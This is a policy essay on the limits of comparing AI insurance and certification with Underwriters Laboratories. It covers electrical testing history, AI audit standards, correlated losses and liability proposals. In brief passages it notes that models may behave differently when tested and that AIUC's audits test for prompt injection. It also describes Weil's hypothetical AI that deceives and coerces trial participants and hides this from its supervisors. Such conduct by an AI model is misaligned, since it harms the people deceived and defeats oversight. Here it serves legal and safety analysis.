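# Limits of the Underwriters Laboratories analogy for insurance-led AI safety certification

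## How fire insurers came to certify electrical products, and the proposal to copy them for AI

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is an American organisation that tests products for safety and lets manufacturers put its mark on those that meet its published requirements. Fire insurers paid to set it up in the 1890s, when electric lighting was new and they had little idea how to judge its fire risk. Some companies and policy writers now want insurers to play a similar role for artificial intelligence by helping to write safety standards, having auditors check AI systems against them, and offering insurance to developers and users whose systems pass. Much of their case rests on what happened with electricity, so it matters who paid for UL, who controlled it, and who made its mark so hard for manufacturers to do without.

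An insurer collects premiums from many customers and pays for the losses of the few who suffer them. Underwriting means judging a risk, deciding whether to cover it, and setting the price and conditions. This is difficult because people tend to take less care once someone else will pay for the loss (moral hazard), and the riskiest customers tend to be the keenest buyers (adverse selection). An insurer that cannot tell good wiring from bad will therefore attract too many customers with bad wiring. Inspections help with both problems, but they help less with correlated losses, which strike many policyholders at once because they share a cause. *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (Lytton, 2014) reports, for example, that the Chicago fire of 1871 destroyed more than 17,000 buildings and did an estimated $196 million of damage. Insurers protect themselves against such losses by buying reinsurance,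 which covers their own largest losses.

### The laboratory above the fire station

The 1893 World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago had miles of electrical wiring running through temporary buildings of plaster and jute. *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories, reports that the fair's insurers considered refusing cover in 1892. Local insurers' associations instead sent for William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer and inspector for the Boston Board of Fire Underwriters. Merrill had already urged the Board to test electrical equipment before it reached the public, but it had turned him down. In Chicago he inspected the wiring and the exhibits, and the insurers issued the policies at least partly because of his inspections.

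After the fair, Merrill opened the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau on the third floor of a fire patrol station, in a room also used as a hayloft. He had two employees, $350 of equipment and, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, "modest support" from two regional insurers' organisations. Some electrical manufacturers also backed him. His first report, dated 24 March 1894, covered an asbestos paper that its maker sold as fireproof, non-absorbent insulation. The paper did not burn, but it absorbed water, so Merrill refused to call it an insulator.

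The National Board of Fire Underwriters, a national association of fire insurers, soon began to contribute. In 1895 the bureau carried out 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. Merrill incorporated it as Underwriters' Laboratories in 1901, under an Illinois charter that allowed it to contract with manufacturers about "the recommendation thereof to insurance organizations". Its clients were manufacturers who wanted to change insurers' opinions of their products.

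A factory could submit one good switch for testing and then ship ten thousand poor ones, so in 1906 Merrill started a label service. Inspectors visited factories, and only goods that matched the approved sample received labels. UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* traces the idea partly to the 1903 fire, which killed 602 people. The theatre's extinguishers were little more than tubes of baking soda, but buyers could not tell this from the outside. In a 1914 speech reprinted in Schulte's *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (2012), Merrill told fire-protection specialists that a laboratory test of a sample was "of itself, insufficient". By then, 60 per cent of UL's work took place outside its laboratories. Its inspectors covered about 1,000 factories, and manufacturers had used about 40 million labels in the previous year.

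### Who paid, and who held the votes

Historians usually date UL's financial independence from the insurers to the middle of the First World War. Lytton gives 1916, as does Wernick in the company history *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*; Underwriters Laboratories itself gives 1917. The break was less clean than all three suggest, because manufacturers were covering most of the running costs well before then and insurers kept control long after.

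The evidence on UL's funding comes from the insurers, who mainly supplied capital, about $300,000. In a May 1912 address that appears in Schulte (2011), *Fire Protection History-Part 49*, the National Board's president, George Babb, said the Board had paid for the buildings and plant and took no rent or dividends. He said UL charged inventors and manufacturers their share of the operating expenses, as nearly as it could work them out. Merrill objected to press notices that credited the Board with large annual contributions, writing that the notices would "not bear analysis" beside the published accounts.

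That figure comes from a tax dispute that UL lost, which also produced the best evidence of who controlled UL. Arnold (1942), writing for the federal Board of Tax Appeals in *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner*, found that a few individuals had held all the stock of the Illinois company in trust for the National Board until 1936, when a non-profit Delaware corporation took over. Of the new corporation's 15 trustees, 13 were officers of fire insurance companies and another was the National Board's general manager. At members' meetings the National Board cast 198 votes, and the 16 other voting members cast one each. So Lytton's statement that Merrill made UL an independent organisation in 1916 is true of its income but not of its ownership.

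Insurers benefited from the arrangement. UL took in about $1.8 million from manufacturers in 1937 and never had to charge its members dues, though they received its research free. Arnold reasoned that insurers gained even when UL's work lowered fire premiums, because cheaper cover brought in more business. When UL appealed, Judge Minton (1943), in *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner*, called it "tightly controlled by the National Board" and said it was founded for "financial gain and business advantage". He was deciding whether UL counted as a charity for tax purposes, so he had reason to stress its commercial side, but the voting figures do not depend on his view of the motives.

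Control also carried a legal risk. A fire hose manufacturer sued the National Board in December 1911, alleging a monopoly in restraint of trade. In later letters to Merrill, a Board official worried about how to keep the Board out of such suits.

### How the mark became hard to avoid

Insurers created part of the demand for UL's approval. As Lytton describes, they made cover conditional on the use of approved building materials. But an insurer can only refuse a policy or charge more for it, so it cannot stop a shop from selling a dangerous lamp to someone who has no insurance.

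Some local governments gave UL's standards legal force. An old ordinance in Alexandria, Virginia, prohibited the sale of electrical goods that did not conform to UL's current lists or to one of three other sets of standards, one of them the National Board's own regulations. The electrical inspector was responsible for removing all other electrical goods from sale. Other local governments wrote UL's standards into their building codes. By the late 1930s UL was telling prospective clients, in a pamphlet that Arnold quotes, that most American underwriters and many federal, state and municipal authorities either accepted or required its listing. The pamphlet was sales material, but manufacturers could easily have checked the claim with their own customers.

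Federal rules went further after 1970, when Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA accepted electrical equipment approved by a "nationally recognized testing laboratory", and named as examples UL and Factory Mutual, another laboratory with roots in fire insurance. In 1973 it published a procedure for recognizing other laboratories, then left it unused for fifteen years. Compliance Engineering Magazine's *Lenny and Goliath* (1995) describes how MET Laboratories, a small Baltimore competitor, fought this, suing in 1982 and again in 1987. The article plainly favours MET's founder, but its most damaging evidence comes from OSHA itself, which admitted in 1984 that it had set up an "OSHA-sponsored equipment testing duopoly".

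OSHA finally issued a new rule, *Safety Testing* (1988), under a court order. The rule removed the two names from 23 provisions, 13 of which had allowed no other laboratory, by the count in OSHA's full text. Any competent laboratory could now apply for recognition if it inspected factories when the product required it and was independent of the manufacturers and the employers who had to use tested equipment. Seven years later, UL still held at least 80 per cent of the market for certifying electrical appliances.

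The law continued to require people to buy certified equipment after UL lost its special position. The City of Saint Paul (2023) tells builders that, with a few exceptions, all electrical equipment installed in Minnesota must carry a recognised laboratory's label.

"Insurer-led" therefore fairly describes UL's origins and the makeup of its board into the 1940s. It fits the later system less well, because manufacturers paid for the work and public authorities were often the ones requiring certification.

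### The mechanism in order

When a faulty socket burned down a customer's building, the fire insurer paid for the damage, though it had neither made nor sold the socket. So insurers investigated fires to learn their causes and funded a laboratory, Underwriters Laboratories (UL), to find dangerous products before they caused fires. Its engineers repeatedly tested similar products to work out the minimum that each type had to withstand, and UL published those requirements.

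A manufacturer who wanted UL's approval sent in a description and samples, and owed the fee whether the product passed or failed. In 1916 the average test took a month. About half of the products passed. A council of outside experts, many of them from insurance companies, had to approve each report by UL's engineers. UL put approved products on lists that went to insurers and public officials, but told only the manufacturer when a product failed.

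UL then added factory inspections and labels. In some industries it also collected labelled goods after months or years of use, retested them and tallied the faults each month, which let it check whether its original tests had been adequate.

Then insurers, cities and buyers asked for the label. Once enough of them did, manufacturers lost sales without it, so they had a reason to pay for testing. The fees paid for more engineers, inspectors and standards. Insurers could then stop contributing money and still get safer buildings to insure.

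### The proposal for AI

The best-known attempt to apply this model to AI comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up. Its founders, Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang, published the essay *Underwriting Superintelligence* in July 2025. Kvist had been the first product and commercial hire at the AI developer Anthropic. In an interview for Cosmos Institute's *What Will You Build For*, he describes his work as underwriting the most advanced AI systems "through insurance and standards".

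The essay argues that if Western developers slow down alone, China may take the lead, but if they rush, accidents may halt the whole field, as it says happened with nuclear power. To avoid both outcomes, it proposes a cycle with three parts. Standards set out what a careful AI company should do, independent auditors test whether each company does it, and insurers price cover according to the results. Because insurers pay when a system fails, they have a financial reason to keep the standards up to date and the audits honest. Claims show where the standards fell short, and the cycle starts again. The founders expect this to move faster than legislation and to bind companies more tightly than voluntary promises.

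The founders offer history as evidence that their proposal can work. Benjamin Franklin helped found a fire insurance company in Philadelphia in 1752, and the essay presents it as an early case of insurers making buildings safer as well as paying for fire damage. UL is the example for electricity. For cars, the founders point to the crash tests that American motor insurers fund, which gave manufacturers a public score to compete on. In the founders' account, each danger was new and growing faster than government could deal with it, and the insurers who paid for the damage organised the response.

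AIUC sells what the essay recommends, so the essay describes the company's business plan as well as arguing for a policy. AIUC insures against failures of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a customer's behalf, and ties the cover to audits against its own standard, AIUC-1.

The comparison with UL holds only if several conditions carry over from electricity to AI. Test results must stay true of the product after it leaves the laboratory, and records of past losses must be good enough to set prices and correct the tests. Losses must be small enough, and independent enough of one another, for premiums and reinsurance to cover them. Insurers must respond to danger by pressing their customers to reduce it rather than by declining the business. Somebody must make the label hard to do without, as cities and OSHA did for UL. Insurers must also stand to lose money from the harm.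 A fire insurer owes money when its customer's own building burns, but an AI developer's insurer owes money for harm to outsiders only if the law makes the developer pay for it.

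## What tests and loss records can show about electricity and about AI

An electric current heats whatever it flows through, and a connection that gets too hot can start a fire. To test for this, engineers run a sample at the largest current the product should ever carry until its temperature stops rising. They compare that temperature with the highest the insulation can withstand. The result from one sample can apply to thousands of units because heating follows a simple law.

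An electrical connection gives off heat at a rate of P = I²R watts, where I is the current in amperes and R is the resistance in ohms. A connection with a resistance of 0.01 ohm gives off 1 watt at 10 amperes and 4 watts at 20. Its temperature settles once it loses heat as fast as the current supplies it. Because more current always produces more heat, a sample that stays cool enough at the highest permitted current will stay cool enough at every lower one, and a suitable fuse cuts off higher currents. Engineers can therefore run one severe test instead of thousands of mild ones. Another connection with the same metal, dimensions and insulation will heat up in much the same way, whoever owns it.

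The factory must also keep making the same connection, so UL added factory inspections to its laboratory tests. It still sends engineers to factories and calls these visits "fundamental to the integrity of our certification Marks" (UL, 2023).

The formula also shows why a connection that passes the test when new can overheat later. If it loosens or corrodes until its resistance reaches 0.1 ohm, the same 10 amperes will produce 10 watts instead of 1. American builders put aluminium wiring into many houses from the mid-1960s to the early 1970s, using products that UL had listed. The wiring worked when new, but over the years some connections loosened and oxidised, and some overheated and caused fires. A short test on a new sample could not reveal this. Retesting after months or years of use might have, but UL did that only in some industries.

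### What insurers knew in the 1890s

James Joule published the heating law in 1841, so the basic physics was half a century old when Merrill opened his laboratory. People knew much less about what caused electrical accidents. *The 'Old AI'* (Clarke and Cooke, 2022) describes a technology whose dangers were poorly understood and argued about for commercial reasons. Edison's company, which sold direct current, used deaths and fires in New York to argue that its competitors' alternating current was the dangerous kind. Clarke and Cooke say that neither current is inherently more dangerous and that the right remedy was to bury the high-voltage lines. They are not historians, and one of them thinks their account probably contains an important error, but the quarrel over the two currents is well known.

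The New York Board of Fire Underwriters published rules for electrical installation in 1881, before the quarrel had ended and 13 years before Merrill's first test report. Clarke and Cooke report that insurers charged less for buildings that followed such rules and used approved products. Insurers must have had few records of electrical fires to work from when they wrote the 1881 rules.

This weakens one common objection to the AI proposal, that insurers know too little about AI to begin. Insurers knew little about electrical accidents too, but with electricity they knew from physics what to measure. Electricity was also a new cause of a loss they already insured, so they knew from long experience of ordinary fires what a burnt building cost, whatever started the fire.

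### Why AI test results carry over less well

A chatbot has no equivalent of the highest permitted current, because its users can type anything. Engineers cannot rank all possible messages from mild to severe, test the most severe and infer how the chatbot will handle the rest. Some users also deliberately search for wording that makes it fail. Developers change their models after certification, sometimes without changing the product's name. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use.

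UL made part of this argument itself in comments to the US standards agency, NIST, writing that for autonomous products "the usual prescriptive approach for product safety is not practical" (UL, 2021). It said AI systems were more malleable than their designers may realise, and cited research in which small physical changes to familiar objects made AI systems behave in unexpected and harmful ways. UL's 2020 standard for autonomous products, UL 4600, calls for a safety case instead. The manufacturer claims that the product is acceptably safe under defined conditions and backs the claim with argument and evidence, which an independent reviewer then checks. A safety case can cover far more than a laboratory test, but it works only if the manufacturer or the reviewer thinks of the right hazards.

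*Humanity's First Exam*, a study by Google researchers (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), tested how well one correct answer from a model predicts the next. It gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points.

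Part of that fall is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The researchers also picked questions on which a failure would surprise people, so their figures are not failure rates for everyday use. An insurer could accept a 3% failure rate if it held steady, because premiums would cover the losses. The results are a bigger problem for a pass-or-fail label, because a model that answers a question correctly may get a close variant wrong, whereas a socket that passes its heating test today will almost certainly pass it tomorrow.

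Tests can still separate better systems from worse ones, as the spread from 8 to 80 points among those 18 models shows. An insurer could use a difference that large to set prices even if neither figure held exactly outside the test, but it would first need evidence that less consistent models cause more of the losses it covers.

For some properties of ordinary software, a proof can do better than any test. For example, a machine-checked proof can show that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It covers all those inputs at once, as the heating test does for a range of currents. But a proof needs an exact statement of what must never happen, and nobody has written one for harmful advice.

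### What the AI certificates cover

A member of the hacker group L0pht proposed a "Cyber UL" for software in 1999, and UL started a cybersecurity certification programme in 2016. Neither made certification a general condition of selling or insuring software. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that even in the mature cyber insurance market, insurers never built the means to verify their customers' security well enough to discipline them.

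UL Solutions, UL's commercial testing and certification company, published UL 3115 for AI products on 31 October 2025. It is an "outline of investigation", a set of requirements that UL can revise faster than a full standard. According to UL Solutions' *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products*, assessors examine technical matters such as reliability and risk management, ethical matters such as bias and privacy, and governance, including record-keeping and data handling. The outline applies to products ranging from circuit breakers with AI safety functions to customer-service chatbots.

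UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two certificates in March, for an energy management system from Qcells and a smart-building platform from Omniconn. The Qcells product plans energy use in data centres from inputs such as weather forecasts, electricity prices and equipment readings. A human operator must approve each plan before it affects any equipment, according to UL Solutions' *Assessing AI Safety of Qcells' Data Center Energy Management System Control Component*. Engineers can list the system's inputs and limit its outputs, so it is much closer to an electrical appliance than a general chatbot is. Success with products like this would not show that the method works for chatbots.

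It is less clear how much testing UL does itself. In UL Solutions' May 2026 interview *Building Trust in AI*, the company's chief scientist, Robert Slone, says it delivers the service "entirely through document review". But the Qcells case study lists product demonstrations, stress tests and tests performed by the customer, and Slone also mentions testing how a system responds under different conditions. These accounts are consistent if customers run most of the tests and UL judges the evidence. In that case, UL relies on the manufacturer more than it did when its own engineers tested the samples.

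UL Solutions' *Service Terms* (2026) make a certificate valid for three years, with a surveillance check every year. The customer must report any change to the product, and UL decides whether the change calls for a new assessment. An unreported change invalidates the certificate. In principle, these terms address the problem of changing models, but they depend on the customer noticing the change, and a company that builds its product on another firm's model may not know when that firm alters it.

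UL acknowledges the limits of its certification. Slone says that it covers a specific version and use at a particular time, and "does not imply the technology is risk-free or permanently approved". Customers may not advertise that UL guarantees any aspect of the product. UL also caps its liability at the fees and expenses the customer paid, so it would owe little if a certified system did great damage. The fire insurers who controlled the old UL had a financial incentive to prevent fires because they paid when buildings burned, and nothing in the new terms replaces that incentive.

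AIUC-1, the standard of the start-up AIUC, does include an insurer's incentive. It also calls for more frequent testing, with AIUC testing AI agents every quarter and an outside auditor reviewing the customer's controls every year. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the tests simulate attacks and look for false statements, data leaks, unsafe use of software tools and harmful output. They also cover prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Before the tests begin, AIUC's staff help the customer fix gaps in its policies and systems.

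In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser points to weaknesses in this arrangement. The standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which system to certify and which of its tools and data to include. The vendor also chooses the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

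AIUC's founders reply that careless certificates would cost them money through insurance claims. UL's history partly supports them, because manufacturers paid its fees too, but insurers who stood to lose money from fires held the votes. The strength of the argument for AIUC depends on how much of each loss the company bears itself and how soon claims arrive. AIUC will have little financial reason to be strict if a bad certificate brings in fees this year and claims five years later.

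### What the loss records can support

A good test might show an insurer that one system is safer than another, but to set a price, the insurer also needs to know how often such systems cause losses and how large those losses are. Insurers commonly judge new risks by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, published in 1982. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry think tank, applied them to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

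| Criterion | What insurers need | The Geneva Association's concern |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of loss | Losses occur by chance, in a fairly predictable pattern | Without systematic checks, insurers cannot tell whether failures are random |
| Maximum possible loss | Insurers can afford the worst case | Failures in health care or finance could be catastrophic |
| Average loss | The typical loss is moderate | Fines or widespread misinformation could make it unusually high |
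| Loss frequency | Many similar customers have enough losses to measure | Records are scarce, though enough losses should occur in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | Customers do not know far more about the risk than insurers do | Insurers struggle to check AI systems and how businesses manage them |
| Adequate premiums | Premiums cover the costs and customers can afford them | Uncertainty raises prices, especially for small firms |
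| Acceptable coverage limits | Policies pay out enough to be worth buying | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | The cover is consistent with social values | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unacceptable |
| Legal permissibility | The cover complies with the law | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

CSIS reports that generative AI fails three of the nine criteria outright, but gives two different lists of which three. One names maximum possible loss, loss frequency and information asymmetry. The other, which matches the Geneva Association's summary, replaces loss frequency with average loss. The difference matters for the comparison with UL because a shortage of losses to count should ease as AI use spreads, but typically very large losses may not shrink. The Geneva Association calls the ratings "inherently subjective" and offers them as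 a basis for discussion. It also finds that older, narrower AI systems, which sort or predict within set limits, meet the criteria fairly well.

Certification could help most with information asymmetry. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriting firms at Lloyd's of London, surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025. CSIS quotes the survey's description of their answers as "informed by views and opinions rather than data in most cases". Insurers often could not tell whether a customer used AI, and they collected little information about its use when they sold policies. An honest audit would tell them which AI systems a customer runs and what controls it has.

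Inspecting AI systems might also help insurers with adverse selection. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 business insurance customers in six countries, firms that had suffered severe failures of generative AI showed more demand for cover. Riskier firms may be seeking insurance, as the theory predicts, or ordinary firms may have learned the value of insurance from a bad experience. An insurer that could inspect the systems would have a better chance of telling these cases apart.

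An audit cannot supply a history of losses, and the known cases are a poor substitute. CSIS lists four: CAD 812 for false information from Air Canada's chatbot, $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost after a deepfake of its executives, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It attributes all four to the same kind of failure, in which a system confidently generates false content, and concludes that a premium for such a risk is a guess.

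The conclusion may be right, but the list supports it only weakly. Arup was the victim of a fraud, the Google figure is a demand, not a payment, and a copyright settlement does not arise from false answers. An insurer would normally put these in separate classes and price each one. A wide range of losses also does not make a risk impossible to price. Fires range from a scorched carpet to a burnt city, and insurers can price ordinary fires because they know roughly how often each size occurs. For AI, they have a few well-known amounts but no reliable data on how often losses of each size occur.

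CSIS cites figures from Testudo Global, a specialist AI insurer, showing that American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Use of generative AI also grew enormously over those years, so an insurer cannot tell whether the risk per customer rose or fell without knowing how many businesses used which systems, and for what. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the one for aviation safety. This would improve the count of failures, but insurers would still need records of use to calculate a failure rate.

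Even a good record of AI losses would soon be out of date. Insurers can learn a lot about the copper wiring that builders install next year from ten years of claims on copper wiring, but they can learn less about a new AI model from claims caused by the one it replaced. The Geneva Association gives the speed of change as one reason why losses are hard to project.

Some insurers use tests in place of the past claims they lack. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Munich Re has covered model drift since 2018. Drift is the loss of accuracy that occurs when the world no longer resembles the data a model learned from. Munich Re's experts examine the system, and the company bases its price on the model's error rate. This is the closest AI insurance comes to the old electrical method, because a measurement made in advance largely replaces a claims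 history. It suits a system with one defined task and a clear way to count mistakes, such as the mortgage-screening tool that Munich Re evaluated and now insures.

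## Losses that strike together or exceed what anyone can pay

A measured error rate like Munich Re's helps an insurer estimate what an average customer will cost. It does not show how many customers will claim in the same year, which the insurer needs to know to decide how much money to hold in reserve.

### How a shared cause changes the price

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $10 million through an AI failure. On average, ten firms have a loss each year, so expected annual claims are $100 million, whatever causes the failures.

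If the failures are independent, the yearly total stays fairly close to that average. Twenty or more firms have a loss in only about one year in 300, so an insurer with $200 million can pay its claims in almost any year. If instead all 1,000 firms use the same model and have losses only when it fails, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the remaining year.

Investors have to put up the money for a bad year in advance, and they will want a return on it. If they want an expected 8% a year on the money they put at risk, each firm's premium is about $107,000 when failures are independent and about $833,000 when they share a cause, although the firm's expected loss is $100,000 in both cases. Many firms would rather go without cover than pay eight times their expected loss.

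Real customers fall between these extremes, because a bad model update might hurt only the firms that use a certain feature or that let the system act without a human check. But they rely on very few suppliers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers of general-purpose models account for over 80% of deployments.

Fire insurers also faced correlated losses, and the Chicago fire of 1871 bankrupted many of them. But fire spreads between neighbouring buildings, so an insurer could limit its coverage in any one district and sell policies in other cities. Covering customers in different cities reduces an AI insurer's risk much less if those customers all use the same model. The insurer would have to spread its coverage across models instead, but many insurers cannot yet tell whether a customer uses AI at all.

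Electrical goods also had shared causes of failure, since a factory could sell one bad socket design all over the country. But those sockets overheated one at a time, as they aged or people overloaded them. An AI developer can change a model for every customer on the same day, so one fault could reach all of them at once.

Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that start with a failure at the model provider. This would keep insurers solvent but leave customers without cover for the failure most likely to hit them all at once.

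### How much cover developers can buy

The insurance cover available now is small compared with a $10 billion loss. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though a person familiar with the policy disputed the figure. Specialist AI insurers offer limits of about $25 million to $50 million.

Before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that its insurance might fall short, in a prospectus filed on 26 October (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, quotes the company as saying its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic also says that one insurer, or even the whole industry,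 may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident.

Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning about a worst-case AI disaster in Anthropic's IPO filing is weak evidence by itself. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, points to firmer evidence in the same filing. Insurance did not fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and the company has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses with no upper limit.

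Trout and colleagues think that businesses could buy AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if insurers pool their incident data and build shared models of possible disasters. That would be at least twenty times the largest specialist limit today. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for AIUC, which would profit from such a market, though his co-authors include people from large insurers, AI developers and universities. Trout and his co-authors judge that private insurers could just about absorb an AI catastrophe costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. Above that, they expect governments would have to provide most of the money.

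A developer that causes more damage than it can pay for is judgment-proof, so the damages it cannot pay do not deter it. A company with $20 billion in assets and no insurance loses $20 billion whether it does $20 billion of harm or $1 trillion. The old fire insurers did not face this problem in the same form because they insured buildings for stated sums and could add up the most they might owe. The harm an AI system might do to outsiders has no stated maximum.

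### Layered cover and the nuclear precedent

Insurers usually divide a large risk into layers. One insurer might pay the first $10 million of a loss and another the next $40 million, so that neither bears the whole sum.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 applies this idea to American nuclear power. Under the current version of the law, each reactor operator buys a private policy. If an accident costs more than the policy pays, all the operators contribute to a shared second layer. The law caps the industry's liability at the two layers combined, and Congress would have to decide who pays for anything above the cap.

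Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes something similar for the developers of the most advanced AI models. They would face strict liability for events that cause a catastrophe, or easily could have, meaning they would be liable whether or not they had been careless. Nobody else would be liable, the law would cap what the developers owed, and they would have to carry insurance.

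Trout points out that a company's assets already limit what it can pay, so a legal cap on liability need not make it more careless. If the cap were well above those assets and the law required developers to insure up to it, they would answer for more harm than they do now. Trout doubts that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would make them any more careful. Compulsory insurance would also restrain developers that underestimate the danger, which are probably over-represented among the most successful ones.

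A sum of $200 billion is 4,000 times the largest specialist limit, so private insurers could supply only a small part of it. Trout and colleagues suggest adding layers above private insurance for losses on that scale. Developers could own a mutual insurer that covers its members. Investors could buy catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. Governments would cover the rest.

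They support the government's role with the example of terrorism insurance, which largely disappeared after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Large building projects stopped and airlines stayed on the ground until the government stepped in. They estimate that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it led insurers to withdraw cover in a similar way and set off a wider slowdown. Trout had argued earlier that governments carry this risk anyway, because they cannot credibly promise to refuse help after a disaster. A formal scheme at least lets them charge for the risk beforehand.

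AI fits the nuclear model badly in several ways. The shared second layer works because dozens of reactors contribute to it. A mutual with three or four large AI developers would spread the loss much less, and their models might fail together because the developers train them in similar ways. A nuclear operator also runs its own reactor, but thousands of businesses run an AI developer's models and decide what tools to connect and how closely to supervise them. If only the developer is liable, those businesses have less reason to take care. Trout replies that developers can prevent harm most cheaply, and that this becomes more true as models act with less human direction.

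Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, makes a more basic objection in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). Engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, and regulators can write that knowledge into rules, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. Weil therefore wants developers and their insurers to bear the risk of catastrophe themselves. He thinks a liability cap makes sense only if the law's main purpose is to compensate victims, and his own proposal doesn't include one.

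### Weil's proposal

Weil starts from the fact that AI developers profit from their systems while other people bear much of the danger. Economists usually recommend making whoever creates such a danger pay for it. A tax works well for carbon dioxide, because a tonne does about the same damage whoever emits it, but nobody can work out the right tax on a particular decision about training a model. Weil prefers liability because courts can often trace an injury to a particular AI system.

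Weil would begin with strict liability. Under ordinary negligence law, an injured person must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, usually by naming a precaution that would have prevented the injury. Strict liability removes that burden. He argues that it would also encourage developers to look for new safety methods, because negligence law requires only the well-established ones.

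Weil would also have legislatures require more liability insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only if it persuaded an insurer to sell it an affordable policy, or investors to set aside enough money to cover the risk. Deployment decisions would then involve someone who has money at stake and is more cautious than the developer. At today's coverage limits, though, a demanding version of this rule would keep the most capable models off the market, except those of developers rich enough to insure themselves.

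Neither measure addresses uninsurable risks, which are possible harms too large for any developer or insurer to pay for. Weil would make developers pay for such risks earlier, through punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals the same danger. Punitive damages are added to compensation to punish or deter.

Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The court finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is $2 billion of expected harm. Weil would divide that $2 billion among the participants, so each would receive $20 million in punitive damages plus $100,000 in compensation.

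Weil sets out the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is one plaintiff's punitive award, and N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. EP measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve that risk, EP is 1, and if they lower the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average EP across all compensable harms. An accident closely related to the catastrophe therefore brings a larger award than a loosely related one.

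Weil wants developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause, but the clinical-trial award achieves this only if such an accident was almost certain to happen. Suppose it had a 1% chance. The developer would then expect to pay 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million, for a risk worth $2 billion. To make up the difference, the court would have to divide the expected harm by the chance of the accident:

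award = (chance of catastrophe × its cost) / chance of the related accident

The formula makes this correction if CT is the compensable harm a developer should have expected before deployment. But Weil says courts can estimate CT from the harm the system actually did, and this removes the correction.

With the correction, the awards soon become enormous. In another invented case, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion loss amounts to $1 billion of expected harm. If a related accident has a 1% chance of happening, the award after that accident must be $100 billion. If the accident has only a 1 in 10,000 chance, the award must be $10 trillion, as much as the catastrophe would cost, and no court could collect it. A developer able to pay $200 billion would face the full deterrent only if the accident had at least a 0.5% chance of happening. The method therefore needs related accidents that are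 much more common than the catastrophes themselves.

### Trout's objections and Weil's own limits

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, makes four objections to this use of punitive damages. Weil answers other critics in his essay on tort law, but much of his reply also applies to Trout's objections.

Trout objects on legal grounds that the awards would be unprecedented, might violate the constitutional guarantee of due process, and would require a change in doctrine across all of tort law. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards well above nine times the compensation would satisfy due process. In the clinical-trial example, the award is 200 times the compensation.

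Weil calls these barriers "formidable". He replies that punitive damages exist partly to deter conduct that compensation alone deters too little, that some precedents allow high multiples, and that state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. But neither can remove a constitutional limit, so developers could still challenge the size of the awards. California and New York also prevent insurers from paying their customers' punitive damages. Under such rules, Weil's awards would give developers, but not their insurers, a reason to be careful.

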